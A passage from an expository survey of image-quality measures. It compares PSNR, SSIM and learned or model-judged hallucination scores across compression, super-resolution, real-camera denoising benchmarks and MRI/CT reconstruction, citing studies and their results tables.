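| Blur | 308 | 23.2 dB | 0.641 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 23.2 dB | 0.580 |
| Random grain | 309 | 23.2 dB | 0.576 |
| Small clockwise rotation | 577 | 20.5 dB | 0.551 |
| Small reduction in size | 694 | 19.7 dB | 0.505 |
| Small shift to the left | 873 | 18.7 dB | 0.399 |

The first six versions have almost the same PSNR but clearly differ in quality. The shifted photograph looks about as good as the original, but its PSNR is 4.5 dB lower than the blurred photograph's.

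Wang and Bovik trace such results to four assumptions that anyone who scores images by MSE makes, usually without noticing:

- **The position of an error doesn't matter.** They sorted an image's pixels by brightness and rearranged a noisy copy in the same way. The MSE did not change, but the noise became much more visible.
- **The picture underneath doesn't matter.** They added one pattern of errors to two photographs. The pattern closely followed the first photograph, and the damage was far more visible in the second.
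- **The sign of an error doesn't matter.** Adding 20 levels to every pixel only brightens an image, while adding or subtracting 20 at random covers it in grain. The MSE is 400 either way.
- **All pixels are equally important.** The same grain is obvious on a face and almost invisible in a patterned area.

Weighting some pixels more than others would address only the last of these. For instance, squaring an error would still remove its sign, whatever the weights.

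Wang and Bovik designed these examples by hand, but they also used a program to search images with equal MSE for those with the highest and lowest SSIM. The images it found also differed greatly in quality, so equal PSNRs can hide a large difference. The examples don't show how often this happens when engineers compare real products.

### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and two colleagues published in 2004, compares small patches instead of single pixels. For a patch of the original (1) and the matching patch of the altered image (2), it multiplies a comparison of brightness, one of contrast and one of pattern:

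SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) × (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ is the standard deviation of its brightness, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the result stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly uniform. A program slides a small window over both images, calculates SSIM at every position and averages the results.

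If C₃ is half of C₂, the contrast and pattern terms simplify to (2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂). With the constants in *AudioLift*, C₁ ≈ 6.5 and C₂ ≈ 58.5, three patches with the same squared error of 100 get different scores:

- Making a patch with an average brightness of 100 brighter by 10 levels gives an SSIM of 0.995.
- Random grain of plus or minus 10 levels on a smooth patch, with a standard deviation of 10, gives 0.72.
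- The same grain on a strongly patterned patch, with a standard deviation of 50, gives 0.98.

All three patches have a PSNR of 28.1 dB. Only the patch with easily visible damage has a low SSIM.

SSIM can also be low for harmless changes, such as the shift to the left in the Einstein test, which got the lowest SSIM in the table. A later version, CW-SSIM, gave that image 0.933 because it compares patterns in a way that tolerates small movements. Wang and Bovik also used CW-SSIM to recognize 2,430 shifted, resized, rotated or blurred digits by matching each to one of ten templates. The error rate was 2.3% with CW-SSIM and 40.4% with MSE.

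The textbook chapter *Image metrics* adds that SSIM can miss errors that affect only colour, because programs usually calculate it from brightness. The result also depends on the window size and the constants. The published figure is still an average, so an image would get 0.99 if 1% of its windows scored 0 and the rest scored 1. A map of the scores at each position would show the damage, but researchers usually quote only the mean.

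### Trials with television viewers

Around 2000, the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), which included broadcasters, companies and research laboratories, tested how well PSNR and newer measures predict viewers' opinions of ordinary television. A report from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 1999) had already described PSNR's correlation with perceived quality as low.

VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000) describes the first trial, in which 16 video systems processed 20 clips and viewers at eight laboratories gave more than 26,000 ratings. Ten organizations submitted programs to predict the ratings, and VQEG reported results for nine. Most of these simulated parts of human vision, such as our difficulty in seeing errors within busy patterns. VQEG added PSNR late, as a reference. Depending on the statistic, PSNR and seven or eight of the nine programs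 performed equally well within the margin of error. VQEG did not recommend any of them.

VQEG offered some possible reasons. Its staff had carefully aligned every processed clip with its original, which removed misalignment, a problem that badly affects PSNR. All the viewers had the same screen size and sat at the same distance, so programs gained nothing from being able to adjust for viewing conditions. The trial also covered a much wider range of clips and faults than earlier studies, perhaps too wide for programs designed around particular faults.

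In *Why Is Image Quality Assessment So Difficult?*, Wang, Bovik and Lu criticized the design of the programs based on human vision. Most of them still added up the differences between the two images, although they weighted the differences more carefully. SSIM grew out of this criticism.

The second trial, reported in VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2003), concentrated on digitally compressed television, and each program did its own alignment. It had 93 viewers and a separate test for each of the two main television formats. The table gives the correlation between each program's predictions and the viewers' average ratings.

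| Program | 525-line television | 625-line television |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 0.938 | 0.886 |
| British Telecom | 0.937 | 0.779 |
| Yonsei University | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| CPqD | 0.835 | 0.898 |
| PSNR | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| NASA | 0.759 | 0.884 |
| Chiba University | 0.681 | 0.703 |

This time PSNR was significantly worse than the best programs. In the 525-line test, its prediction differed from the viewers' average rating by more than two standard errors on 46 of 63 clips, compared with 29 for NTIA's program. The International Telecommunication Union then judged four of the programs accurate enough to standardize, according to VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II (FRTV-II)*.

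The earlier tie may be partly due to a weak statistical test. When VQEG applied the formula it had used to compare correlations in the first trial to the 525-line results, two programs' correlations had to differ by at least 0.35 to count as different, so even 0.938 and 0.681 would have tied. VQEG separated the programs with a more sensitive test, which compared the sizes of their prediction errors.

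The programs' rankings also depended on the test set. NASA's program did worse than PSNR on one format but was nearly the best on the other. British Telecom's was also nearly the best on one format, but only slightly better than PSNR on the other. A developer who had seen only one of the two tests could have chosen a program that did poorly on the other.

PSNR stayed in use as the baseline that a new measure should beat. VQEG's *Multimedia Phase I* trial, which ended in 2008, led to the standardization of several newer measures and of the version of PSNR used as the baseline.

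*An Algorithm for Repairing Low-Quality Video Enhancement Techniques Based on Trained Filter* (2011) cites a finding by Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari that helps to reconcile these results with the Einstein photographs. PSNR is reliable for comparing versions of the same video made with the same type of compression program, but not for comparing different videos. Compressing one clip more heavily makes similar errors grow in similar places, so a lower PSNR normally means a worse picture. The Einstein photographs, however, contain quite different kinds of error.

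### A lower PSNR and higher ratings

Super-resolution programs enlarge a small image and fill in the missing detail. In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) trained the same neural network in two ways. They trained one version, SRResNet, to minimize MSE. They trained the other, SRGAN, to match the original in features that an image-recognition network extracts, and to fool another network, the discriminator. The discriminator learned to tell enlarged images from real photographs.

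Both versions enlarged images to four times their original width and height, producing 16 pixels for each one they received. Twenty-six people then rated the original photographs and the results of eight methods from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The table shows the average ratings for 100 photographs.

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | Viewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (repeats pixels) | 25.02 dB | 0.661 | 1.11 |
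| Bicubic (smooth interpolation) | 25.94 dB | 0.694 | 1.47 |
| SRCNN | 26.68 dB | 0.729 | 1.87 |
| SelfExSR | 26.83 dB | 0.739 | 1.89 |
| ESPCN | 27.02 dB | 0.744 | 2.01 |
| DRCN | 27.21 dB | 0.749 | 2.12 |
| SRResNet | 27.58 dB | 0.762 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 dB | 0.669 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | – | 1 | 4.46 |

SRGAN was the viewers' clear favourite, but it has a lower PSNR than bicubic interpolation, an old and simple method. Its SSIM is also lower. Without SRGAN, ranking the methods by PSNR gives exactly the same order as the viewers' ranking, and the same is true on the two smaller sets of images in the study. A researcher who had tested only the other methods could reasonably have concluded that PSNR was a good guide to which method looks best.

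SRGAN's advantage was smaller on a set of only five images, where viewers gave it 3.58 and SRResNet 3.37, and the difference was not statistically significant. Viewers were rating how good each picture looked, not whether its details were correct.

### The perception–distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that a better formula for measuring closeness to the original can't remove the conflict with viewers' judgments, such as those about SRGAN.

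They distinguish distortion from perceptual quality. Distortion is the average difference between a program's outputs and the originals, by MSE, SSIM or any other formula. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images, whether or not each one resembles its own original. Imagine an ideal observer who sees either a real image or an output, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The chance of a correct answer is

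p = ½ + ½ × d

where d is the total variation distance between real images and outputs. It is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution, so that the observer can only guess, and 1 if they have nothing in common.

PSNR can favour a blurred image over a realistic one because a degraded image usually fits many possible originals. Suppose a pixel near a blurred edge was originally either 0 (black) or 200 (light grey), with equal probability. A program that outputs 100 has a squared error of 10,000 in both cases, and no other value gives a lower mean squared error (MSE). But an image full of such averages looks blurred. A program that picks 0 or 200 at random produces a sharp edge. It is exactly right half the time and has a squared error of 40,000 the other half, so its MSE is 20,000. The realistic output therefore has twice the MSE, which lowers its PSNR by 3 dB.

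A program never has to give up more than that to produce perfectly realistic images. Let m be the average of all the originals that fit the input, weighted by their probability. The true original x differs from m by some amount, and so does an original x̂ that the program picks at random with the same probabilities. The two differences are independent, so their squares add:

mean of (x̂ − x)² = mean of (x̂ − m)² + mean of (x − m)² = 2 × mean of (x − m)²

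The mean of (x − m)² is the lowest MSE any program can reach, and the random picks have the same distribution as real images. SRGAN's PSNR is 2.4 dB lower than SRResNet's, which is within this limit.

Other distortion measures have the same problem as squared error. A program could avoid compromises between possible originals by always choosing the most likely one, but then less likely originals would never appear in its output. Blau and Michaeli tried this rule on noisy images of handwritten digits mixed with blank squares. As the noise increased, more of the output was blank. They also proved that if the input leaves the original uncertain, minimizing a distortion measure cannot guarantee realistic images, whichever measure is used.

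Blau and Michaeli then examined how realistic the outputs can be at each level of distortion. Allowing more distortion never lowers the best attainable realism, because it gives developers more programs to choose from. They also showed that the tradeoff between distortion and realism is steepest at the extremes. When a program is already close to the lowest possible distortion, a small further gain in PSNR can make its outputs much less realistic.

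The tradeoff applies only to programs near the limit. A program far from it can improve in both respects at once, which probably explains why PSNR was consistent with the viewers' judgments of the seven other methods in the SRGAN study.

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution methods using six distortion measures and an automatic score for how natural an image looks. Whichever distortion measure they used, no method combined very low distortion with a very natural appearance. The methods that produced the most natural-looking images had nearly twice the MSE of the most accurate ones. The score is only a substitute for people's opinions, though it had agreed well with them in a super-resolution contest.

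Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting a score for realism alongside a score like PSNR, because a program that ignored its input and returned random photographs would get a perfect score for realism. A method that does better on both scores is the better choice. Otherwise, the choice depends on how the images will be used.

The same conflict affects file compression. Blau and Michaeli (2019) showed in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* that requiring images to look natural generally means larger files or more distortion. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) treats this three-way tradeoff as the starting point for a separate field.

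### Where fidelity matters more than appearance

Suppose a distant camera has recorded a number plate, and one character could equally well be a 3 or an 8. A program that minimizes MSE produces a blur between the two, so viewers can see that the character is uncertain. One designed for realism outputs a crisp 3 or 8 that is wrong half the time, with no sign of doubt in the image. The blur is better for a police officer, and it also has the higher PSNR.

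Blau and Michaeli give medical imaging as a case where accuracy may matter more than appearance. Ledig and colleagues likewise warn that methods that invent fine detail might be less suitable for medicine and surveillance. PSNR does not measure realism, which is an advantage in such uses because convincing detail in the wrong place lowers the score. But an image with a high PSNR can still get an important detail wrong, since a small structure in a scan may occupy far less than 1% of the pixels.

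Wang and Bovik did not want engineers to abandon MSE, but suggested comparing new methods on several measures. In one of their examples, two filters restored the same blurred, noisy photograph. The filter designed to minimize MSE produced an image with an MSE of 1,064, and the filter designed to maximize SSIM produced one with an MSE of 1,116. The second image was visibly crisper, and its PSNR was only 0.2 dB lower.

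Reporting PSNR together with SSIM has become standard practice, according to *Image metrics*. The chapter also describes learned measures such as LPIPS, which compare the features that a neural network extracts from two images. These agree better with people's judgments, but they depend on a particular trained network and have its biases. For video, *Explore Cross-Codec Quality-Rate Convex Hulls Relation for Adaptive Streaming* pairs PSNR with VMAF, a measure associated with Netflix.

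*Image Thresholding* (2026) describes PSNR as widely used despite its imperfect correlation with human vision. *AudioLift* uses both PSNR and SSIM to compare the front view of its moving heads with reference frames, which tests whether the program reproduced a particular recording. A soundtrack doesn't determine exactly how a speaker's head moves, so a convincing head could score lower on both measures if it nods at a slightly different moment.

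## Denoising and super-resolution: artificial test images versus real photographs

PSNR requires a perfect version of the picture as a reference. For a compressed image, that is the original file. A grainy photograph taken at night has no clean original, so for years researchers took a good photograph, damaged it with a formula, ran their program on the damaged copy and measured how close the result came to the original.

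To make artificial test images for denoising, researchers add a random number to every pixel of a photograph, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ. For super-resolution, they shrink the photograph by bicubic downsampling, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of nearby pixels in the large image, with the same pattern of weights everywhere. Shocher, Cohen and Irani (2017), in *"Zero-Shot" Super-Resolution using Deep Internal Learning*, note that researchers usually did this shrinking with the default setting of one command in MATLAB, a mathematics program.

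Such test sets cost almost nothing to make, have exact references and give every laboratory images damaged in the same way. But developers of learned programs made their training images with the same formulas, so the programs were trained on the kind of damage used in the test rather than the kind a camera produces.

### Noise from a camera

Light reaches a sensor as separate photons that arrive at random, so a brighter pixel has more noise. The electronics add noise that doesn't depend on brightness. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, describe the total as

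σ²(y) = β₁y + β₂

where y is the true brightness from 0 to 1, and β₁ and β₂ depend mainly on the camera and its ISO setting, which controls how much it amplifies the signal. If β₁ is 0.001 and β₂ is 0.0001, the standard deviation is 0.01 for a black pixel and 0.03 for one at 80% of full brightness. In the artificial images it is the same for both.

The camera then changes the noise. Each point on a typical sensor records only one colour, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring points, which spreads a single error over several pixels and colours. Brightness correction and JPEG compression alter the noise further. The noise in a finished photograph is therefore blotchy, unlike artificial noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel.

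Real noise is also weaker than the usual test noise. The noise in Plötz and Roth's raw photographs (sensor data before the camera processes it) was equivalent to a σ of about 2.7 on the 0–255 scale. Most denoising studies used a σ of at least 10, which gives at least 13 times the squared error. Plötz and Roth believe this choice of σ was mostly a historical accident that nobody had questioned.

### The Darmstadt Noise Dataset

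To get reference images for real noise, Plötz and Roth put a camera on a tripod and photographed each scene twice. One shot used the lowest ISO setting and a long exposure, which gives an almost noise-free picture. The other multiplied the ISO by n and divided the exposure time by n, which gives the same brightness but much more noise.

The two shots still differed slightly in other ways. The researchers masked objects that had moved, corrected tiny camera shifts, rescaled the brightness and filtered out gradual changes in the lighting. In simulations, these corrections raised the PSNR of the reference, measured against the true clean image, from 43.1 to 53.7 dB. The best denoisers reach about 47 dB, so an uncorrected reference would have been too inaccurate for comparing them.

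The Darmstadt Noise Dataset has 50 scenes from four cameras, one of them a phone. Plötz and Roth cut 1,000 pieces from the photographs and tested eight denoisers on them, giving each one the noise level. Two of them, MLP and TNRD, had been trained on clean images and copies with added Gaussian noise. BM3D, from 2007, needs no training. It finds similar patches within a picture, stacks them and filters them together. Several newer methods had beaten it on artificial noise.

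The table gives the mean PSNR in decibels. For the middle column, the researchers first rescaled the raw values to make the noise roughly Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, as most denoisers assume. The last column uses a different kind of image, so its values cannot be compared with the others.

| Method | Raw data | Raw data, rescaled | Finished images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 46.63 | 47.14 | 34.61 |
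| WNNM | 46.29 | 47.10 | 34.44 |
| NCSR | 42.86 | 47.06 | 33.81 |
| K-SVD | 45.53 | 46.86 | 36.55 |
| EPLL | 46.34 | 46.85 | 33.51 |
| MLP (learned) | 42.70 | 45.70 | 34.14 |
| TNRD (learned) | 44.98 | 45.69 | 29.92 |
| FoE | 45.77 | 44.11 | 34.49 |
| No denoising | 39.39 | 39.39 | 29.98 |

BM3D has the highest PSNR in both raw columns. With rescaled noise, the two learned methods score about 1.4 dB lower, so their squared error is roughly 40% higher. WNNM and NCSR, two of the newer methods that had seemed better than BM3D, score practically the same as it does. On finished images, TNRD's outputs are on average slightly further from the reference than the noisy photographs are.

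The comparison slightly disadvantages MLP, which was available only for noise with a σ of 10, 25 or 35. This limitation doesn't apply to TNRD, because Plötz and Roth trained ten versions of it for different noise levels and used the closest match.

BM3D's lead also depends on whether the denoising is done on the raw data or the finished images. On finished images, K-SVD, which is about as old, is almost 2 dB better. But running BM3D on the raw data before processing raises the PSNR of the finished images from 34.61 dB to 37.86 dB, a bigger gain than switching to any other program in the last column. Tests that add artificial noise to finished images could not have shown this difference.

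### What realistic training recovered

Phones have small sensors, so even their low-ISO photographs are too noisy to serve as references. Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown therefore combined 150 consecutive shots into each clean image for the Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset (SIDD), described in *A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras* (2018). They had to align the shots piece by piece because the phones' image stabilization moved parts of the picture by up to a few pixels, even with the phones on a vibration-free table. The dataset has about 30,000 noisy images of ten indoor scenes, taken with five phones.

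The older methods did well here too. On raw data, BM3D reached 45.52 dB, while DnCNN, a popular neural network trained on Gaussian noise, reached 43.30 dB. On finished images, DnCNN had the lowest PSNR of the 13 methods, at 23.66 dB, and a version of K-SVD had the highest, at 27.51 dB.

Abdelhamed and colleagues then retrained DnCNN on their own clean images, once with the real noise and once with Gaussian noise of the same average strength. The version trained on real noise had the higher PSNR and clearly beat BM3D at both low and high noise levels. The network had been capable of removing real noise all along, but it had learned from the wrong examples. (Its lead over BM3D is probably somewhat flattering, since the training and test images came from the same scenes and phones.)

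Collecting real pairs is slow, so Guo, Yan and colleagues tried to simulate a camera more faithfully in *Toward Convolutional Blind Denoising of Real Photographs* (2018). They trained one network, CBDNet, on several kinds of noise and tested it on the finished images of the Darmstadt dataset.

| Training noise | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32.52 dB |
| Stronger in bright areas | 33.70 dB |
| Gaussian, then simulated camera processing | 37.41 dB |
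| Stronger in bright areas, then simulated camera processing | 37.57 dB |
| As above, plus 120 real noisy photographs | 38.06 dB |

BM3D's PSNR on this benchmark is 34.51 dB, so depending on its training images, the same network is 2 dB worse or 3.5 dB better than BM3D. Nearly all of the improvement comes from simulating the camera's processing. Even so, the best version of CBDNet is only 0.2 dB ahead of what Plötz and Roth got by running BM3D on raw data, though their approach requires the raw data and a good estimate of the noise.

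A denoising network trained on simulated images can still fail on photographs if the simulation omits one step, such as JPEG compression. On a separate set of JPEG photographs, CBDNet reached 40.02 dB when its training images had no JPEG compression, which was below the 41.04 dB reached by WNNM, a method that is not a neural network. CBDNet reached 41.31 dB when its training images included JPEG compression.

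Real noise has since become a standard part of testing. The *NTIRE 2020 Challenge on Real Image Denoising* (2020) judged entries only on real noisy images and supplied SIDD for training. *TM-BSN* (2026) describes SIDD and the Darmstadt dataset as the two widely used real-world test sets. Artificial noise is still used as well, and *CascadedGaze* (2024) reports results on both SIDD and four sets of photographs with added Gaussian noise. SIDD covers only ten indoor scenes and five phones, so a high score on it does not show how well a program handles a moving crowd at night.

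### When the blur is not bicubic

Super-resolution has a similar problem because the blur in a real photograph varies between pictures, depending on the lens, the sensor and small movements of the photographer's hand. Shocher and colleagues compared EDSR+, a leading network of the time, with a small network that trains only on the photograph it has to enlarge. The small network shrinks that photograph further, learns to undo the shrinking, and applies what it has learned to the photograph itself. On a standard set of images shrunk by bicubic interpolation and then enlarged to twice their size, EDSR+ scored 38.20 dB and the small network scored 37.37 dB. When the researchers shrank images with other kinds of blur, the small network scored about 1 dB higher than EDSR+, using only a rough estimate of the blur.

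Those images were still artificial. In *Toward Real-World Single Image Super-Resolution*, Cai, Zeng and colleagues (2019) used a zoom lens to make pairs of real photographs. They photographed each scene at a focal length of 105 mm for the detailed reference and at 50, 35 and 28 mm for the smaller versions, then aligned the pictures by computer. Their dataset, RealSR, has 595 pairs from 234 scenes, taken with two cameras.

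They trained each of three networks separately on bicubic images, on images with varied simulated blur and noise, and on the real pairs. The table gives the mean PSNR on 30 real test photographs at each scale. Bicubic interpolation, which involves no learning, reaches 32.61 dB for doubling and 27.99 dB for quadrupling.

| Network and scale | Bicubic training | Varied simulated training | Real training |
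|---|---|---|---|
| VDSR, doubled | 32.63 dB | 32.65 dB | 33.64 dB |
| SRResNet, doubled | 32.66 dB | 32.69 dB | 33.69 dB |
| RCAN, doubled | 32.91 dB | 32.92 dB | 33.87 dB |
| VDSR, quadrupled | 28.03 dB | 28.06 dB | 28.63 dB |
| SRResNet, quadrupled | 28.09 dB | 28.12 dB | 28.67 dB |
| RCAN, quadrupled | 28.28 dB | 28.31 dB | 28.88 dB |

On real photographs enlarged to four times their size, SRResNet trained on bicubic images scores only 0.10 dB higher than plain interpolation. Its lead was 1.64 dB in the SRGAN study, where the test images were also bicubic. The two studies used different photographs and training sets, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large drop. *Component Divide-and-Conquer for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2020) also reports that networks trained on bicubic images scored close to plain interpolation on a second collection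 of real photographs.

Unlike the order of the denoising methods, however, the order of the three networks did not change. RCAN is best and VDSR worst in every column, so a developer who had chosen a network by its score after bicubic training would have chosen correctly. But the choice of network mattered much less than the choice of training images. VDSR trained on real pairs scores higher than RCAN trained on bicubic images at every scale, although RCAN is far larger, with more than 400 layers.

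Varied simulation helped much less here than simulated camera processing had helped CBDNet, probably because the simulated blur was still unlike the lens's real blur. Training on one real camera did carry over to the other, though it lowered scores by about 0.3 dB on average. That loss can be a large part of the gain over plain interpolation. On Nikon photographs enlarged twofold, RCAN beat interpolation by 0.64 dB after training on Nikon pairs and by 0.35 dB after training on Canon pairs. Both were high-end cameras on tripods with the same type of zoom lens. Cai and colleagues had no reference images for phone photographs, so they could judge those results only by eye.

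### Scoring invented detail

Newer super-resolution programs are generative and, like SRGAN, produce sharp, plausible pictures, usually with lower PSNR. They can also turn a stone into something with feathers or replace the lettering on a sign. Two recent studies tried to measure this invented content directly, both using an AI model that can read images.

Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, give GPT-4o the small input, the enlarged output and the true original. They use a long prompt to have it rate the output from 1 (significant hallucination) to 5 (little or none) and explain its rating. Changes of meaning count much more than changes of texture that a viewer would not find out of place.

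Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, break the judgment into small questions. A model called Qwen3-VL lists things visible in the original, such as objects, lettering, colours and textures, and writes a question with a short answer about each. It then does the same for the output. Next, the researchers measure how strongly each image supports each answer:

s = average log-probability of the answer given the image − the same without any image

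The score, called VHA, has two parts:

forward part = average over the original's questions of [s(original) − s(output)]

reverse part = average over the output's questions of max(0, s(output) − s(original) − 0.5)

VHA = forward part + reverse part

A higher VHA means more hallucination. The forward part rises when something in the original is missing or changed in the output, and the reverse part rises when the output contains something new. Answers with too little support in their source image count as zero. Scoring one image pair takes about 101 seconds, so Ryou and colleagues also trained a small network, VHA+, to predict the score directly from the two images in 17 milliseconds.

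To check the scores, they ran six generative programs on 90 photographs from RealSR and asked 200 people to rate the 540 outputs for hallucination while ignoring sharpness and noise. Each output received about 20 ratings. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the average rating, where 1 would mean that both give the same order.

| Measure | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.010 |
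| LPIPS | 0.083 |
| PSNR | 0.162 |
| Distance between CLIP image features | 0.282 |
| Qwen3-VL, simple request for a rating | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-VL, with the prompt from *Hallucination Score* | 0.543 |
| VHA | 0.618 |
| VHA+ | 0.659 |

PSNR is nearly useless for this purpose. In one of Ryou and colleagues' examples, an output that turns a building into a rock formation has a higher PSNR than a more faithful one. A rock face of about the right colour and brightness can match a building fairly well pixel by pixel.

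Averages over many images can mislead in the same way. Ren and colleagues compared three generative programs on 3,000 images. StableSR had the lowest PSNR, at 23.26 dB, against 23.68 dB for SeeSR and 23.55 dB for PASD. But when GPT-4o rated the outputs for invented content, it gave one of the two worst ratings to 25% of StableSR's outputs, 38% of SeeSR's and 57% of PASD's. Choosing by PSNR would therefore have ruled out the program that did best on this measure.

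### Limits of a model as judge

In a check with 11 raters and 276 outputs, GPT-4o's ratings were about as close to the average human rating as individual people's ratings were. They also changed little when Ren and colleagues repeated them six times. But a consistent rating can still be wrong, since a model can misread the same sign every time. The 0.543 in the table comes from a smaller model given the same prompt, so it is not a test of GPT-4o.

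Even VHA+, the best measure in the table, leaves more than half of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Ryou and colleagues also chose the VHA thresholds that gave the best agreement with these same ratings, which makes VHA look slightly better than it is. Other values they tried lowered the rank correlation by less than 0.03.

The scoring methods rank some programs differently, so a buyer's choice could depend on which method they use. On RealSR photographs, StableSR ranks last of the six generative programs under VHA but second under VHA+. GPT-4o rates StableSR above SeeSR on the same photographs, while VHA ranks SeeSR higher.

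VHA is also an average, so it can hide a single error. The prompts allow at most 18 questions about an image. With all 18, if a changed shop name lowers the support for one answer by 3, the forward part rises by only 3/18, or about 0.17, and other answers that happen to have more support in the output can cancel that rise. GPT-4o's single rating doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show where in the image the invented detail is.

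Blurred images do well on both scores. Plain bicubic interpolation gets 4.67 out of 5 from GPT-4o, better than any of the super-resolution programs, because a blurred picture has little detail that could be wrong. A hallucination score should therefore be read alongside a measure of picture quality. Both scores also require the true original, so researchers can use them to compare programs in a laboratory, but someone enlarging an old family photograph can't use them to check the result for hallucinations.

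A score that only approximates human judgment becomes less trustworthy once developers train against it. Ryou and colleagues retrained one of the six programs, VOSR, to lower its VHA+ score while keeping its pictures sharp. On RealSR, VHA+ fell from 0.93 to 0.64, but VHA, which VHA+ is meant to predict, fell only from 1.02 to 0.95. PSNR rose by half a decibel, so the program did become more faithful by at least one independent measure. The 200 people had rated only the original VOSR, not the retrained version.

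## Medical scan reconstruction: high average scores with missing or invented structures

Programs that produce MRI and CT scans often have to fill in detail that their input lacks, as super-resolution programs do. They might invent a blood vessel or leave out a tumour, which is more serious than putting the wrong name on a shop sign in a photograph.

### From measurements to an image

An MRI scanner measures an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe edges and fine detail. Hardware limits how fast the scanner can collect lines of frequencies, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer lines. A CT scanner measures how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along many straight paths, and measuring from fewer angles exposes the patient to less radiation.

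In both cases the measurements y depend on the image x:

y = Ax + noise

Here A describes what the scanner measures. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, many different images fit them. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or any other pair with that sum. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* that such measurements generally can't determine a single image even without noise, so the program needs assumptions about what scans look like.

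In compressed sensing, the established approach, engineers write down the assumptions in advance. One version, total-variation minimization, looks for an image that fits the measurements while keeping changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels as small as possible. A neural network learns its assumptions from complete scans. Developers discard some measurements from each scan and train the network to recover the full image from the rest. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that the less data the scanner collects, the more likely a reconstruction is to lose features of the tissue or show them where they don't belong.

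### What a small lesion does to the score

Features of 10 pixels or fewer can matter for a diagnosis, according to Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. Take a lesion of 3 × 3 pixels in a scan of 320 × 320 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A reconstruction with a mean squared error of 0.001 has a PSNR of 30 dB. If it also misses the lesion, which is 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, the mean squared error rises by

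9 × 0.3² / 102,400 ≈ 0.000008

and the PSNR falls to 29.97 dB.

If SSIM uses windows of 7 × 7 pixels, only 81 of the 98,596 possible positions overlap the lesion. Even if the score in all 81 fell from 0.96 to 0, the image's average would fall by less than 0.001. An invented structure of the same size would have an equally small effect.

### Six networks and three tests

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, looked for failures that high average scores could hide. They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, and compared them with compressed sensing.

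In one test, a program searched for a tiny change r to the image that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. If f is the network, the program looked for an r that makes

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

large while r itself stays small. In another test, the researchers added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to scans and checked whether they were still visible after reconstruction. They also changed the number of measurements. The table summarizes the results, with a dash where the article describes none.

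| Network | Trained on | Tiny changes | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | Severe errors | Visible | Not possible |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | – | Badly blurred | Worse |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | Severe errors | Clearly visible | Better |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | Severe errors | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | Medical CT | Severe errors, but less unstable | – | Worse |
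| Ell 50 | Simulated ellipses, for CT | – | All lost | Much worse |

Deep MRI shows why one test isn't enough. It clearly reproduced the added symbols and letters, although it had never trained on any. But an invisibly small change to the scan made it produce false structures that looked like real anatomy. This change is more dangerous than a larger, still almost invisible one, which distorted the image so badly that a doctor would have rejected it.

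The decline with more measurements is the oddest result, since extra data normally improve a reconstruction. Each network was trained at one sampling rate and had probably learned to remove the errors that occur at that rate. Ordinary tests use that same rate, so they can't reveal the problem. The problem matters in practice because some Philips scanners let the operator choose the rate for every scan. Antun and colleagues conclude that a hospital might need hundreds of separately trained networks.

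Compressed sensing still worked well under the tiny changes that had ruined the networks' images. Antun and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks, rather than the difficulty of the task, had caused the failures.

### Attacks on compressed sensing

However, the program had searched for changes that harm the networks, and nobody had done the same for compressed sensing. Two teams then searched for changes that harm each method.

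Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimization. For each method they searched for the noise e that maximizes the error

‖f(y + e) − x‖, with ‖e‖ no larger than a fixed limit

In experiments on simple signals, handwritten digits, simulated ellipses and real knee scans, neural networks were always at least as robust as total-variation minimization. With medium or strong random noise, they were also more accurate.

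In one check by Genzel and colleagues, the strongest noise made a network show false ellipses in the simulated images. The same false ellipses appeared when they reconstructed the images from the same noisy measurements with total-variation minimization. The noise had in effect added ellipses to the measurements, so the network was faithfully reproducing its input rather than inventing structures.

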